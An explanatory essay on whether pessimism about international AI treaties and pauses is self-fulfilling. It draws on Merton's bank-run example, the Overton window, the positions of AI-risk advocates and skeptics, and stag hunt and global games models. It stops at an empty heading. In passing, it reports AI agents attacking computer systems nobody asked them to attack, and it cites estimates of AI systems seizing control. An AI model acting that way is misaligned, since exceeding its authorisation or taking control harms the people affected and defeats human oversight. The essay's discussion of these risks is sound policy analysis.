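# Self-fulfilling pessimism about AI coordination and the range of acceptable policy

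## What does it mean for pessimism about AI coordination to be self-fulfilling?

Pessimism about AI coordination is the expectation that companies and governments will fail to limit advanced artificial intelligence together. It is self-fulfilling when holding or voicing that expectation helps cause the failure. In a dispute among people who work on AI risk, many researchers say publicly that no treaty or pause will happen, and advocates of limits reply that such remarks make a treaty less likely. Both sides draw on the self-fulfilling prophecy, an old concept from sociology, and the Overton window, a newer one from American policy work.

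### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, defined it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) as a "false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in a new way, which makes the false belief come true. In his invented example, set in 1932, a rumor spreads that the Last National Bank is insolvent, although it is sound. Depositors who believe the rumor queue up to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails because no bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once. The failure then appears to confirm the rumor. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit. He also gave an example closer to arms control, in which two nations become convinced that war between them is inevitable, each arms against the other, and the stockpiles help bring about the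 war.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gave a stricter definition. A belief is self-fulfilling if someone makes it true by acting on it, and the outcome would have been different had they believed otherwise. The reason for the second condition is to distinguish self-fulfilling prophecies from ordinary correct beliefs. For example, depositors also run from banks that are already insolvent, and in those cases their belief didn't cause the insolvency.

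Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think their belief merely reflects reality. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they know this is the reason. Biggs therefore calls it a self-enforcing convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The evidence for Merton's famous example, a rumor that ruins a sound bank, is weaker than its fame suggests. Biggs reviewed the statistical work on American bank runs and found clear evidence that runs forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. The banks that failed in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story, already differed financially from those that survived. Large depositors, who knew more about a bank's books, tended to stay with the solvent banks. So a rumor can damage a bank without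 determining whether it fails, and anyone who alleges a self-fulfilling prophecy has to show that the bank was sound to begin with.

### From the bank to a treaty

Suppose two governments would each accept a limit on AI training if they were confident that the other would keep to it. Officials in the first country expect the second to stay out, so they draft no terms, fund no inspection technology, and push their own AI program harder. Officials in the second country see this and conclude that the first was never interested. No treaty follows, and each side cites this as evidence that its pessimism was realistic.

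Under Biggs's test, the two governments' pessimism was self-fulfilling if they would have reached a deal had they expected one. If they would have refused anyway, because they valued the military uses of AI too highly or because inspectors could not catch cheating, then the pessimists were just correct. Many cases fall between these two. For example, low expectations might cut the chance of a treaty from 20% to 10%, and the treaty might have failed at either figure.

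The AI case departs from Biggs's definition in one respect, because many of the participants see the loop plainly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described industry leaders as agreeing that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no company could risk slowing down alone. A company that races only because its rivals race, and knows it, resembles the British driver more than the panicked depositor. A change in expectations could still change the outcome, but telling such a company that it has made a mistake won't help, because it hasn't made one. It needs a reason to expect its rivals to slow down too.

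Merton doubted that education campaigns could dislodge a self-fulfilling belief and put his trust in institutions, chiefly federal deposit insurance, which removed depositors' reason to run on banks. An average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations in the four years around the crash of 1929, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the insurance and other banking laws came in. Insurance probably explains only part of the decline. Biggs cites an estimate that state insurance schemes in the 1920s halved the suspensions that runs caused, but runs caused only a small share of all suspensions.

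### What the parties would have to agree on

People who want limits on advanced AI mostly fear that developers will build systems they cannot control. In their 2026 draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimate, common among experts, of a roughly 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction. They argue that nobody yet knows how to give such systems reliable goals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out that AI now speeds up the building of its successors and that a swarm of AI agents recently attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Limits also have costs. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from AI,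 the loss of the American lead, expense for industry, and surveillance powers that a government could abuse.

Few parties would have to agree. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems, and most of that work happens in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made a deal that nobody enforced elsewhere, it might hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow if the United States and China lead.

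*Coordination* is the broadest of several easily confused terms for what these parties might do. It means that several companies or states limit AI development together, each on condition that the others do. A *pause* is a halt to training more capable systems, either for a set time or until some condition is met. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe and strong public support, according to the text reproduced in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS).

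*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Amodei says explicitly that training would continue under his proposal while companies took the time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirmed that they had. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies used the same word in July 2026, when they asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Someone can therefore expect every pause to fail and still think pacing has a fair chance.

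A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Companies cannot sign one. They can make promises to each other, but Amodei warns that some of these would be legally difficult without government support. The draft by Scher and colleagues shows what a strict treaty might contain. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (specialized AI chips, 16 of which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

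*Verification* covers the technical and legal means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. Scher (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describes these as tools that give one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules. Inspectors would do for a treaty roughly what insurance did for the bank, by giving each side a reason to expect the others to comply. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. Doubt about verification is thus partly a claim about engineering, which new engineering can answer but optimism alone cannot.

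### The Overton window

Advocates also worry about which policies governments will consider. The range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without looking extreme is usually called the Overton window. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center, prospective donors wanted to know why they should fund an organization that passes no laws. Overton answered that legislators can enact only what the public will accept, so someone has to change public opinion. He spoke of a "window of political possibilities" and never published the idea. His colleagues renamed it after his death in 2003.

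Russell (2006), the Mackinac Center's earliest account for general readers, arranges all the possible policies on an issue along an upright yardstick. Politicians can safely support only the policies within one stretch of it, the window. In Michigan in the 1980s, the window included small changes to home-schooling rules, but charter schools were well outside it. Twenty years later, charter schools were established and had become risky to attack. To bring about such a shift, Russell recommends the slow, ordinary work of doing research, showing people what has worked elsewhere, and persuading them. The Mackinac Center holds that politicians themselves seldom move the window.

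Popular use has drifted far from this. In the version that spread through American television and activist handbooks, campaigners move the window by demanding something outrageous, so that a lesser demand looks moderate. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* calls this a "mutant strain." It accepts that such framing effects occur but argues that demands people find foolish also provoke a backlash, citing "abolish the police" as an example. On Overton's account, a researcher who favors an AI treaty should explain why it is a good idea, whereas on the popular account, the same researcher might call for a permanent ban on AI, without wanting one, to get a slowdown.

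Neither version explains much. Observers locate the window by looking at which policies politicians will support, so saying that politicians came to support a policy because the window moved only repeats the observation. Joseph Lehman, Overton's friend and colleague, concedes most of this in *The Overton Window*, an essay for The Daily Wire. He calls the edges of the window a judgment call and says that no single mechanism shifts it. Persuasion can shift it, and so can a crisis. The Covid pandemic, for example, made closures and travel bans acceptable within weeks. The New Republic objected in 2016 that the concept draws attention to the few activists who supposedly move the window and away from the voters whose opinions actually change. The complaint that gloomy researchers "narrow the Overton window" on AI is therefore incomplete without an account of who heard them and what those people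 would otherwise have done.

### Unlikely, impossible, not worth working for

Three pessimistic statements often pass for one another: that a treaty is unlikely, that it is impossible, and that it is not worth working for. A little notation helps to separate them. Let *p* be the chance of a treaty if nobody makes any further effort, and *q* the chance if some group of people does. Let *V* be the value of the treaty, and *C* the cost of the effort, including whatever else those people could have done with their time. The effort is worth making when

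(*q* − *p*) × *V* > *C*.

A treaty is unlikely if *p* and *q* are both small, impossible if *q* is zero whatever anyone does, and not worth working for if the inequality fails. The inequality can hold even when both probabilities are small. If a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty from 2% to 3%, the treaty would remain very unlikely, but the gain of one percentage point may justify a great deal of work if *V* is anything like the value of humanity's survival. Scher and colleagues take this position, writing that the political will for their agreement does not exist but that the agreement is still worth pursuing.

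A person can also reject the work because of a judgment about *V*, without making any forecast. Amodei, for example, thinks that the proposals for a pause in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra months.

The kind of work matters too. Slow Boring recalls that in 1991 it would have been a waste of time to ask friendly American politicians to back same-sex marriage, while the writers who began to argue for it in public were not wasting theirs. (Hindsight picked this example. Plenty of long shots from 1991 are still long shots.)

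"Impossible" is the vaguest of the three words, since people rarely attach a date or a condition to it. A treaty that is impossible this year, or until inspectors can tell what a data center is doing, may be possible later. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they expect governments to become willing once leaders understand the danger. That expectation is optimistic, because two leaders could both be frightened of AI and still not trust each other.

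The three statements also differ in how easily they could become self-fulfilling. Someone can think a treaty is unlikely and still work for one, but someone who thinks it isn't worth the work stops, and if enough people stop, nobody finds out what *q* was. The advocates' charge is therefore strongest against the last statement. It applies to a plain forecast only if people who hear that a treaty is unlikely conclude that it isn't worth working for.

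### Holding a belief and voicing it

How pessimism about AI coordination could become self-fulfilling depends on who is pessimistic. A president who expects China to cheat can prevent a treaty by never opening talks, even without voicing that expectation. A researcher's private pessimism affects only a few personal choices, such as which project to join or whether to sign a letter. But once the researcher shares it with a journalist or a senator, other people may act on it.

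According to Biggs, the speaker's standing matters because listeners tend not to check what an accepted expert says, so a mistaken belief can survive long enough to come true. Even anonymous signals have some effect. Biggs describes an experiment in which researchers secretly inverted a music website's popularity rankings, so that the most downloaded songs appeared to be the least downloaded. Users then downloaded the supposed favorites more and the real favorites less, although the very best songs gradually climbed back.

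If the banking evidence is any guide, public pessimism should most influence people who, like the small depositors, have no other source of information. Voters, donors and junior officials are in that position with AI treaties. A government with its own intelligence service and technical staff is more like the large depositor, who could discount the rumor.

A pessimistic forecast can also make the outcome it describes less likely. Merton mentioned this case in passing as the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior so that it fails to come true. If a well-known scientist announces that treaty talks are about to collapse, the announcement may persuade some governments to give up and frighten others into sending better negotiators.

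## Who makes the charge, and how do the pessimists answer?

The charge comes mostly from people who campaign for limits on AI. They aim it at colleagues in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems under human control. These colleagues often share their fear of AI but doubt that anyone will agree to slow it down.

### The charge

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made an influential early version of the charge in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She accused the field of a double standard. Its members had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence despite the difficulty, yet they dismissed slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Grace called this a "can't do attitude" and compared it to that of a friend who keeps finding new reasons not to go to the beach. If researchers had treated technical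 safety the same way, she argued, they would have given up in 2005.

Grace complains that people stopped thinking about the option, which is a milder charge than saying they made it fail. She has no firm view on whether any particular slowdown would be wise, but she points out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, and hardly any country pursues human cloning, although she knows of no explicit international agreement against it.

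In 2023 Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur, and Gabriel Alfour turned the complaint into an accusation. They kept hearing safety researchers reason that a halt would be best but is infeasible, so they would back something milder and avoid sounding extreme. Leahy and Alfour argued that everyone who reasons this way makes it harder for the next person to call for a halt. They wrote that researchers who feel stuck in the Overton window "ARE the Overton window." Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Prominent safety researchers had endorsed such policies, and Leahy and Alfour say that people then told them most of the field did not want a halt. Their accusation covers silence and moderate endorsements as well as spoken pessimism.

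Alfour later designed a lobbying plan for the campaign group ControlAI and described the results in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026). Policy experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding regulation. ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about both, and 112 of them backed its campaign in little more than a year. Most of the lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence, so Alfour concludes that the obstacle was ignorance and that persuading them was the easy part. A commenter was less impressed, noting that only 35 of the 112 sat in the 650-member House of Commons. Signing a statement commits a politician to little, and of the five MPs the commenter looked up, only one seemed to have spoken publicly about superintelligence.

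Holly Elmore, who organizes the campaign group PauseAI US, tells a similar story in *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026). When she started, about three years earlier, safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible, that voters did not care enough about AI, and that extinction was too weird a subject for a mass movement. By June 2026, according to Elmore, Americans ranked the danger from AI above abortion and guns, and former senator Mitt Romney was calling extinction risk the country's most urgent priority.

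Both stories suggest that some experts misjudged politics, but neither shows that the experts' pessimism held anything back. If opinion moved as fast as Elmore says while the experts were pessimistic, their pessimism did little to slow it, unless opinion would have moved even faster without them.

The question has since reached a wider audience. *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI* (2026), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Malo Bourgon, asks in its notes whether resignation is "itself part of the danger." Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

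### Four premises

None of these writers sets out the argument in full. Assembled from its parts, it has four premises:

1. Whether companies and governments agree to limit AI depends partly on what each expects the others to do.
2. What AI researchers say in public changes those expectations.
3. An agreement is within reach if the expectations change.
4. Voicing doubt about an agreement does more harm than good.

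The charge needs all four. If researchers' words move nobody, for instance, then their pessimism is harmless.

Grace offers a simple model of how expectations could matter. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI or to pass. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose 10 units. If no catastrophe follows, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. The expected payoffs to you are:

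| | The other player passes | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You pass | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

If you expect the other player to pass, you do better by passing too, since 0 beats −1, and if you expect them to build, you do better by building, since −6 beats −10. Two players with identical interests can therefore end up both passing or both building, depending on what they expect of each other.

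This holds only for some levels of risk. Write *d* for the chance of catastrophe and keep Grace's other numbers. Building alone then yields 9 − 20*d*, which beats passing whenever *d* is below 45%. Against a player who builds, building yields −1 − 10*d* and passing yields −10, so building is better whenever *d* is below 90%. Expectations therefore determine the outcome only when *d* is between 45% and 90%. Below that range both players build whatever they expect, and above it both pass.

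Grace made the numbers up, and she notes that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building the AI. A larger loss strengthens her point. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 units, the lower threshold would fall to about 1% and the upper one would stay at 90%, so expectations would matter at almost any risk that worried researchers believe in. But the players would have to agree on the risk, because a government that puts it at zero will build regardless.

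The advocates offer mostly personal experience as evidence that researchers' words change expectations. Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that if you seem ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners treat the belief as shameful, and if you present it as an obvious threat, they are more likely to take it seriously. Leahy and Gabe say that junior people in the field defer to its leaders and funders. Both claims are plausible, but they are about conversations and workplaces, so they are weak evidence that researchers' words change what the Chinese government expects.

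The advocates say more about whether an agreement is achievable. *An easy coordination problem* (2026) asks what stops Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei from agreeing to pause, given that all four have called AI a grave danger. It argues that they are rich, clever and well connected, and that surely one of them could reach China's leader. Commenters replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei may keep their power only as long as their companies keep advancing, and that Musk has already made one deal with Altman and would hardly want another. They added that a company that trusts its own safety methods may think a rival's victory more dangerous than the race.

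Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky hope that fear will lead governments to cooperate. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. A senator who hears from a researcher that AI might kill everyone has a reason to want a treaty, but if the researcher also says that no treaty will happen, the senator has a reason not to try for one.

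Advocates also cite precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties during the Cold War. China, the rival American skeptics usually mention, has binding rules on deepfakes and on labeling AI-generated content. Those rules show that China is willing to regulate AI, but they do not limit how capable its systems can become.

Another common objection is that nobody knows what a treaty would contain. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* replies that governments can start negotiating before they settle the technical terms. When a reader pointed out that MIRI had already published a draft, the response was that such drafts "won't go anywhere." Even people who argue for a treaty seem pessimistic about particular ones.

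The advocates hardly defend the last premise, that voicing doubt does more harm than good. Voicing doubt can expose flaws in a plan while there is still time to fix them, and the advocates don't weigh that benefit against the harm in any of these texts. Leahy and Gabe's own rule, that people should publicly state their true beliefs about grave matters, seems to require a sincere pessimist to speak up.

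### The case that a pause is impossible

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* (2026) treats the danger as serious but argues that no rational government could choose to pause. According to the essay, a pause would need four conditions, none of which holds: the game between rivals continues indefinitely, each side can verify that the others comply, pausing is the rational choice, and uncertainty favors caution.

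The condition about an endless game comes from the Folk Theorem, a result in game theory showing that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation, because anyone who cheats today loses the benefits of cooperating later. The essay argues that superintelligence could end the game, since whoever passes some threshold of capability first may pull so far ahead that the others give up. If the chance that someone passes the threshold is *h* each year, the chance that nobody has passed it after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. When *h* is 5%, that chance is about 36% after 20 years and 8% after 50.

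This proves less than the essay claims, because cooperation doesn't require an endless game. Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheater gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. They can sustain cooperation if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another, even if the game is certain to end eventually. The essay makes a better argument in a footnote, which says that a cheater in the AI race ends the game by winning it, so nobody may be left in a position to punish the cheating.

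The essay argues that verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Everyone would learn of a nuclear attack within minutes, but a forbidden AI project can look exactly like ordinary software work or safety research until it passes the threshold. A commenter suggested banning the most advanced chip factories and giant data centers, which are hard to hide. The author agreed that these are easier to check, but replied that a better algorithm might let a project pass the threshold with less computing power.

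In its argument about rationality, the essay assumes that nobody can estimate how likely a rival is to cheat, so it uses a rule called minimax regret. For each option, you work out how far your result could fall short of the best one you could have had, and then you choose the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. If you pause and a rival secretly wins, you have lost the enormous prize of being first. If you cheat and get caught, you suffer sanctions or even military strikes, which are terrible but limited. Under this rule, cheating is therefore the rational choice.

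The same commenter pointed out that this leaves out the possibility that the winner may lose control of the superintelligence and die with everyone else. In that case the regret from racing could also be enormous, and the rule no longer clearly favors racing. The author conceded that the model assumes the prize is worth having, but added that a pause would still leave development to the most reckless cheaters, the people we should least want to build superintelligence.

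According to the essay, a country can pause safely only if it is almost sure that its rivals are not cheating, and it can never be that sure. Cheating also gets easier as it goes on, because each secret advance makes the remaining work easier.

This argument is consistent with the advocates' first premise, because each country's choice depends on what it expects of the others. But it implies that no statement by a researcher, however hopeful, could provide the near-certainty that a pause would need. The essay tentatively suggests that the United States and China instead develop AI together so that neither wins alone, which would also take a fair amount of trust.

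Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reach a similar verdict by looking at politics instead of game theory. Their paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, calls binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" at present. They argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. International bodies also lack the power to enforce rules, and countries disagree about basic facts.

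Governments also have far less money than the industry they would have to oversee. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which Chatham House says is less than the major private labs spend in a week.

Wilkinson and colleagues are pessimistic only about the period before a crisis. They think a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or a loss of control over an AI system could suddenly make agreement possible, as the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 did for nuclear safety rules. To prepare, they want governments to draft treaty frameworks now, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and open diplomatic back channels. They ask for more work on treaties despite their pessimism, but a minister who reads only their main finding might put that work off until a crisis.

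The Internet Governance Project, a digital policy research group, published its criticism in June 2026, after Anthropic said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI. The group doubts that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would trust one another enough to stop, or would open their most advanced technology to foreign inspectors. It argues that each would gain by breaking an agreement, and that nobody could force a large country to comply even if inspectors caught it breaking the terms.

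The group thinks research into verification does not address the main difficulty. It had earlier promoted a neutral international body to determine who was behind cyberattacks, and found that the hard part was getting rival states to commit to the body, not knowing what to build.

The Internet Governance Project also doubts that a pause is needed. It disputes the idea that AI able to improve itself would become all-powerful, and it fears the worldwide surveillance of computing that a pause would involve. Advocates can dispute the group's view of the danger, but they can hardly accuse it of self-fulfilling pessimism, because it does not want the agreement in the first place.

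### How pessimists defend speaking up

The simplest answer from pessimists who do want an agreement is that the obstacles exist whatever anyone says about them. If China refuses to show its model weights to foreign inspectors, it does so to protect its secrets, and optimism about coordination won't change that. This answer is weaker when the obstacle is mutual distrust, because distrust is itself an expectation about what the other side will do.

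They also argue that so few people work on AI governance that pursuing a treaty that will not happen takes time from work that might succeed. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that American work on AI governance employed about 200 researchers and the equivalent of about 56 full-time advocates. *tlevin's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, argued in 2024 that effective operators in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. Busy policymakers rely on signals of credibility, so they may stop listening to a group known for unreasonable-sounding demands, even on other issues. tlevin admitted to knowing of little systematic evidence either way.

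In 2024 MIRI's communications manager wrote that several people had urged the institute to be more diplomatic and less bold. MIRI researcher Aaron Scher defends a treaty partly by pointing to the weaknesses of the alternatives. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on a treaty proposal, he says that if American companies just try to stay ahead of China, they may have only a couple of months to solve the safety problems. If he is right, the more modest plans are also unlikely to work.

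A further worry is that false hope leads people astray. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose view appears in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, fears that Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign for a ban could draw people away from easier wins and into bad bargains, such as concentrating AI development in very few hands. He also fears that the campaign might produce the despair its advocates complain about. People who hear that only a decades-long international ban can save them, and who think such a ban will never happen, may conclude that any work on AI risk is pointless. MacAskill says some people already react this way to climate change.

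Finally, people can plan for a world with little political will without predicting one. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ranked plans by how much political will each assumes. Plan A assumes a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown. Plan D assumes something like current conditions, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to get safety measures adopted. Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems seize control at about 7% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D, and later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%.

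Researchers who work on Plan D may be preparing for the case in which help is most needed, whether or not they expect it to happen. They also have a reason to want an agreement, since by the estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by more than half. Advocates can still object that the ranking is based on a fixed level of political will, which they are trying to change. Greenblatt has not given up on an agreement. In July 2026 he and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario for Plan A, which depends on the United States and China reaching a deal by 2029.

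## When can the expectation that a treaty will fail make it fail?

The advocates' first premise is that whether companies and governments agree to limit AI depends partly on what each expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when this is true. Whether the premise holds depends on what a country would gain by racing alone and how confident each side was to begin with.

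### The stag hunt

The standard model is the stag hunt, and Grace's game of building or passing was one version of it. It comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which the political scientist Robert Jervis retells in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A group of hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Any of them can run off after a rabbit, which gets him a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. They all prefer the stag, so the only reason to leave is the fear that somebody else will. When two sides are in a stag hunt, each prefers joint restraint but holds back only if it is confident that the other will.

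Suppose that the United States and China each choose between restraining AI development and racing. In invented units, the payoffs to you are:

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be your estimate of the probability that the other side restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to you on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above 2/3.

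| Your confidence in the other side | Value of restraint | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.80 | 2.95 | Restrain |
| 85% | 3.40 | 2.85 | Restrain |
| 70% | 2.80 | 2.70 | Restrain |
| 60% | 2.40 | 2.60 | Race |
| 30% | 1.20 | 2.30 | Race |
| 20% | 0.80 | 2.20 | Race |

A fall in confidence from 70% to 60% makes a government switch from restraint to racing, but a fall from 95% to 85% or from 30% to 20% doesn't change its choice. If one government switches and the other notices, the other's confidence collapses and it races too. Each then gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4. This meets Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, since both would have shown restraint if they had stayed confident.

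In this game, pessimistic talk does immediate harm only when a government's confidence is close to the threshold. If Scher and colleagues are right that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist, the US and Chinese governments are probably near the bottom of the table, where more pessimism would not change their decisions today. It could still lengthen the time it takes for their confidence to reach two-thirds.

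### When racing pays regardless

If the lone racer's payoff is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because whoever builds superintelligence first would dominate the other side, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. That is more than the 4*p* from restraint at every level of confidence. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race, because it would get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back.

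This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both governments would rather have 4 each than 2 each, but neither will restrain itself, whatever it expects of the other. A prediction that their treaty will fail is correct but does not cause the failure, just as a run on Merton's bank would not cause its insolvency if the bank were already insolvent.

The conclusion holds if the two sides play the game only once. Jervis points out that if they play it indefinitely, it comes to resemble the stag hunt. Expectations then matter again, because the threat of retaliation deters a government only if it expects the other side to reward restraint.

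### What Jervis added

Jervis used both games to explain arms races. His subject was the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade.

He also described something close to the advocates' charge, 44 years before Grace made hers. If a hunter says he suspects one of the others, the rest become more afraid that he will leave. That makes them more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to go. Unlike the hunter, an AI researcher isn't one of the parties who must cooperate. When a researcher in California says that China will never keep a treaty, the remark matters to Beijing only to the extent that Beijing takes it as a sign of what Washington will do.

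Pessimism can also prevent an agreement without being voiced, because officials who expect no agreement may never consider one. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favored building. It left out the case in which neither built.

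Jervis divided the remedies into changes to the payoffs and changes to expectations. States become more likely to cooperate if they would gain more from cooperating, gain less from cheating, lose more in a breakdown, or lose less if cheated. They also become more likely to cooperate if each expects the other to. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest of these influences on the security dilemma. He illustrated this with a plan from the 1970s to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He argued that the guarantee would make them more likely to stay, because nobody would need to rush to be among the first to sell. The guarantee resembles the deposit insurance that Merton favored.

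Verification can do the same for an AI treaty. If inspectors catch a secret training project early, the country that kept its word can restart its own program before it falls far behind. Suppose this raises the lone restrainer's payoff in the stag hunt from 0 to 1. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and it beats racing when *p* is above 1/2. A government whose confidence has slipped to 60% would still restrain itself.

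The same improvement would not lead to restraint in the prisoner's dilemma. Restraint would be worth 1 + 3*p* and racing 2 + 3*p*, so racing would still be worth one unit more at every level of confidence. For restraint to become the better choice at high confidence, inspectors would have to catch cheats soon enough to cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to below 4.

Jervis also suggested breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check on the other along the way and would lose little from any one betrayal. But he recognized that reassurance can fail. British governments in the 1930s treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances who could be reassured, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War. Jervis wrote that this policy "helped destroy Europe." In the payoff table, a government gets its worst result when it restrains itself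 against a rival that is determined to race.

### Which outcome should we expect?

The stag hunt has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides show restraint and one in which both race. Each is stable because neither side can gain by switching on its own. You can't read directly from the payoffs which one will happen. Talk therefore seems able to make a large difference, since anything that makes the two sides optimistic might lead them to the better outcome.

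The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a rule called risk dominance for choosing between stable outcomes. In a symmetrical game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher expected payoff if the other side is equally likely to restrain or race. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe it as the best response to a uniform belief. In the original stag hunt, restraint has an expected payoff of 2 and racing 2.5, so racing is risk-dominant, although both sides would be better off if both restrained. If verification raises the lone restrainer's payoff to 1, the two actions tie at 2.5, and any higher payoff makes restraint risk-dominant.

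*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proves a theorem that is the reason to take this rule seriously. In a global game, each player sees only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. We can apply this to the stag hunt by adding a bonus *b* to the value of restraint, whatever the other side does. The bonus might be large if AI turns out to be more dangerous than people thought, or negative if it turns out to be safer. When *b* is below −1, racing is better no matter what the other side does, and when *b* is above 2, restraint is. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt.

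A government that estimates *b* at just above −1 should restrain itself only if it is almost certain that its rival will. But there is about an even chance that the rival's estimate is slightly lower, and a rival whose estimate is below −1 will definitely race, so this government races too. A government with a slightly higher estimate must then allow for rivals that race for this reason, and it also races. The same reasoning, starting just below 2, leads governments with lower and lower estimates to restrain themselves. The two lines of reasoning meet at *b* = 0.5, where a government that gives its rival a 50% chance of restraint is indifferent between racing and restraint. As the errors in the estimates shrink toward zero, governments restrain themselves above that point and race below it.

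This counts against the simplest version of the charge. In the original stag hunt *b* is 0, so if the theorem applies, both governments race no matter how favorably anyone talks about cooperation. To change the outcome, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with better inspections or convincing evidence of danger.

But the theorem covers only two players with two options each. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended it to any number of players and options in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*. They again found a single outcome, but it can depend on fine details of the errors in players' information. Nobody could know those details in a game with several companies and governments. Both outcomes can also become possible again if the players rely mainly on the same public information, such as statements by experts.

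### Why public statements get extra weight

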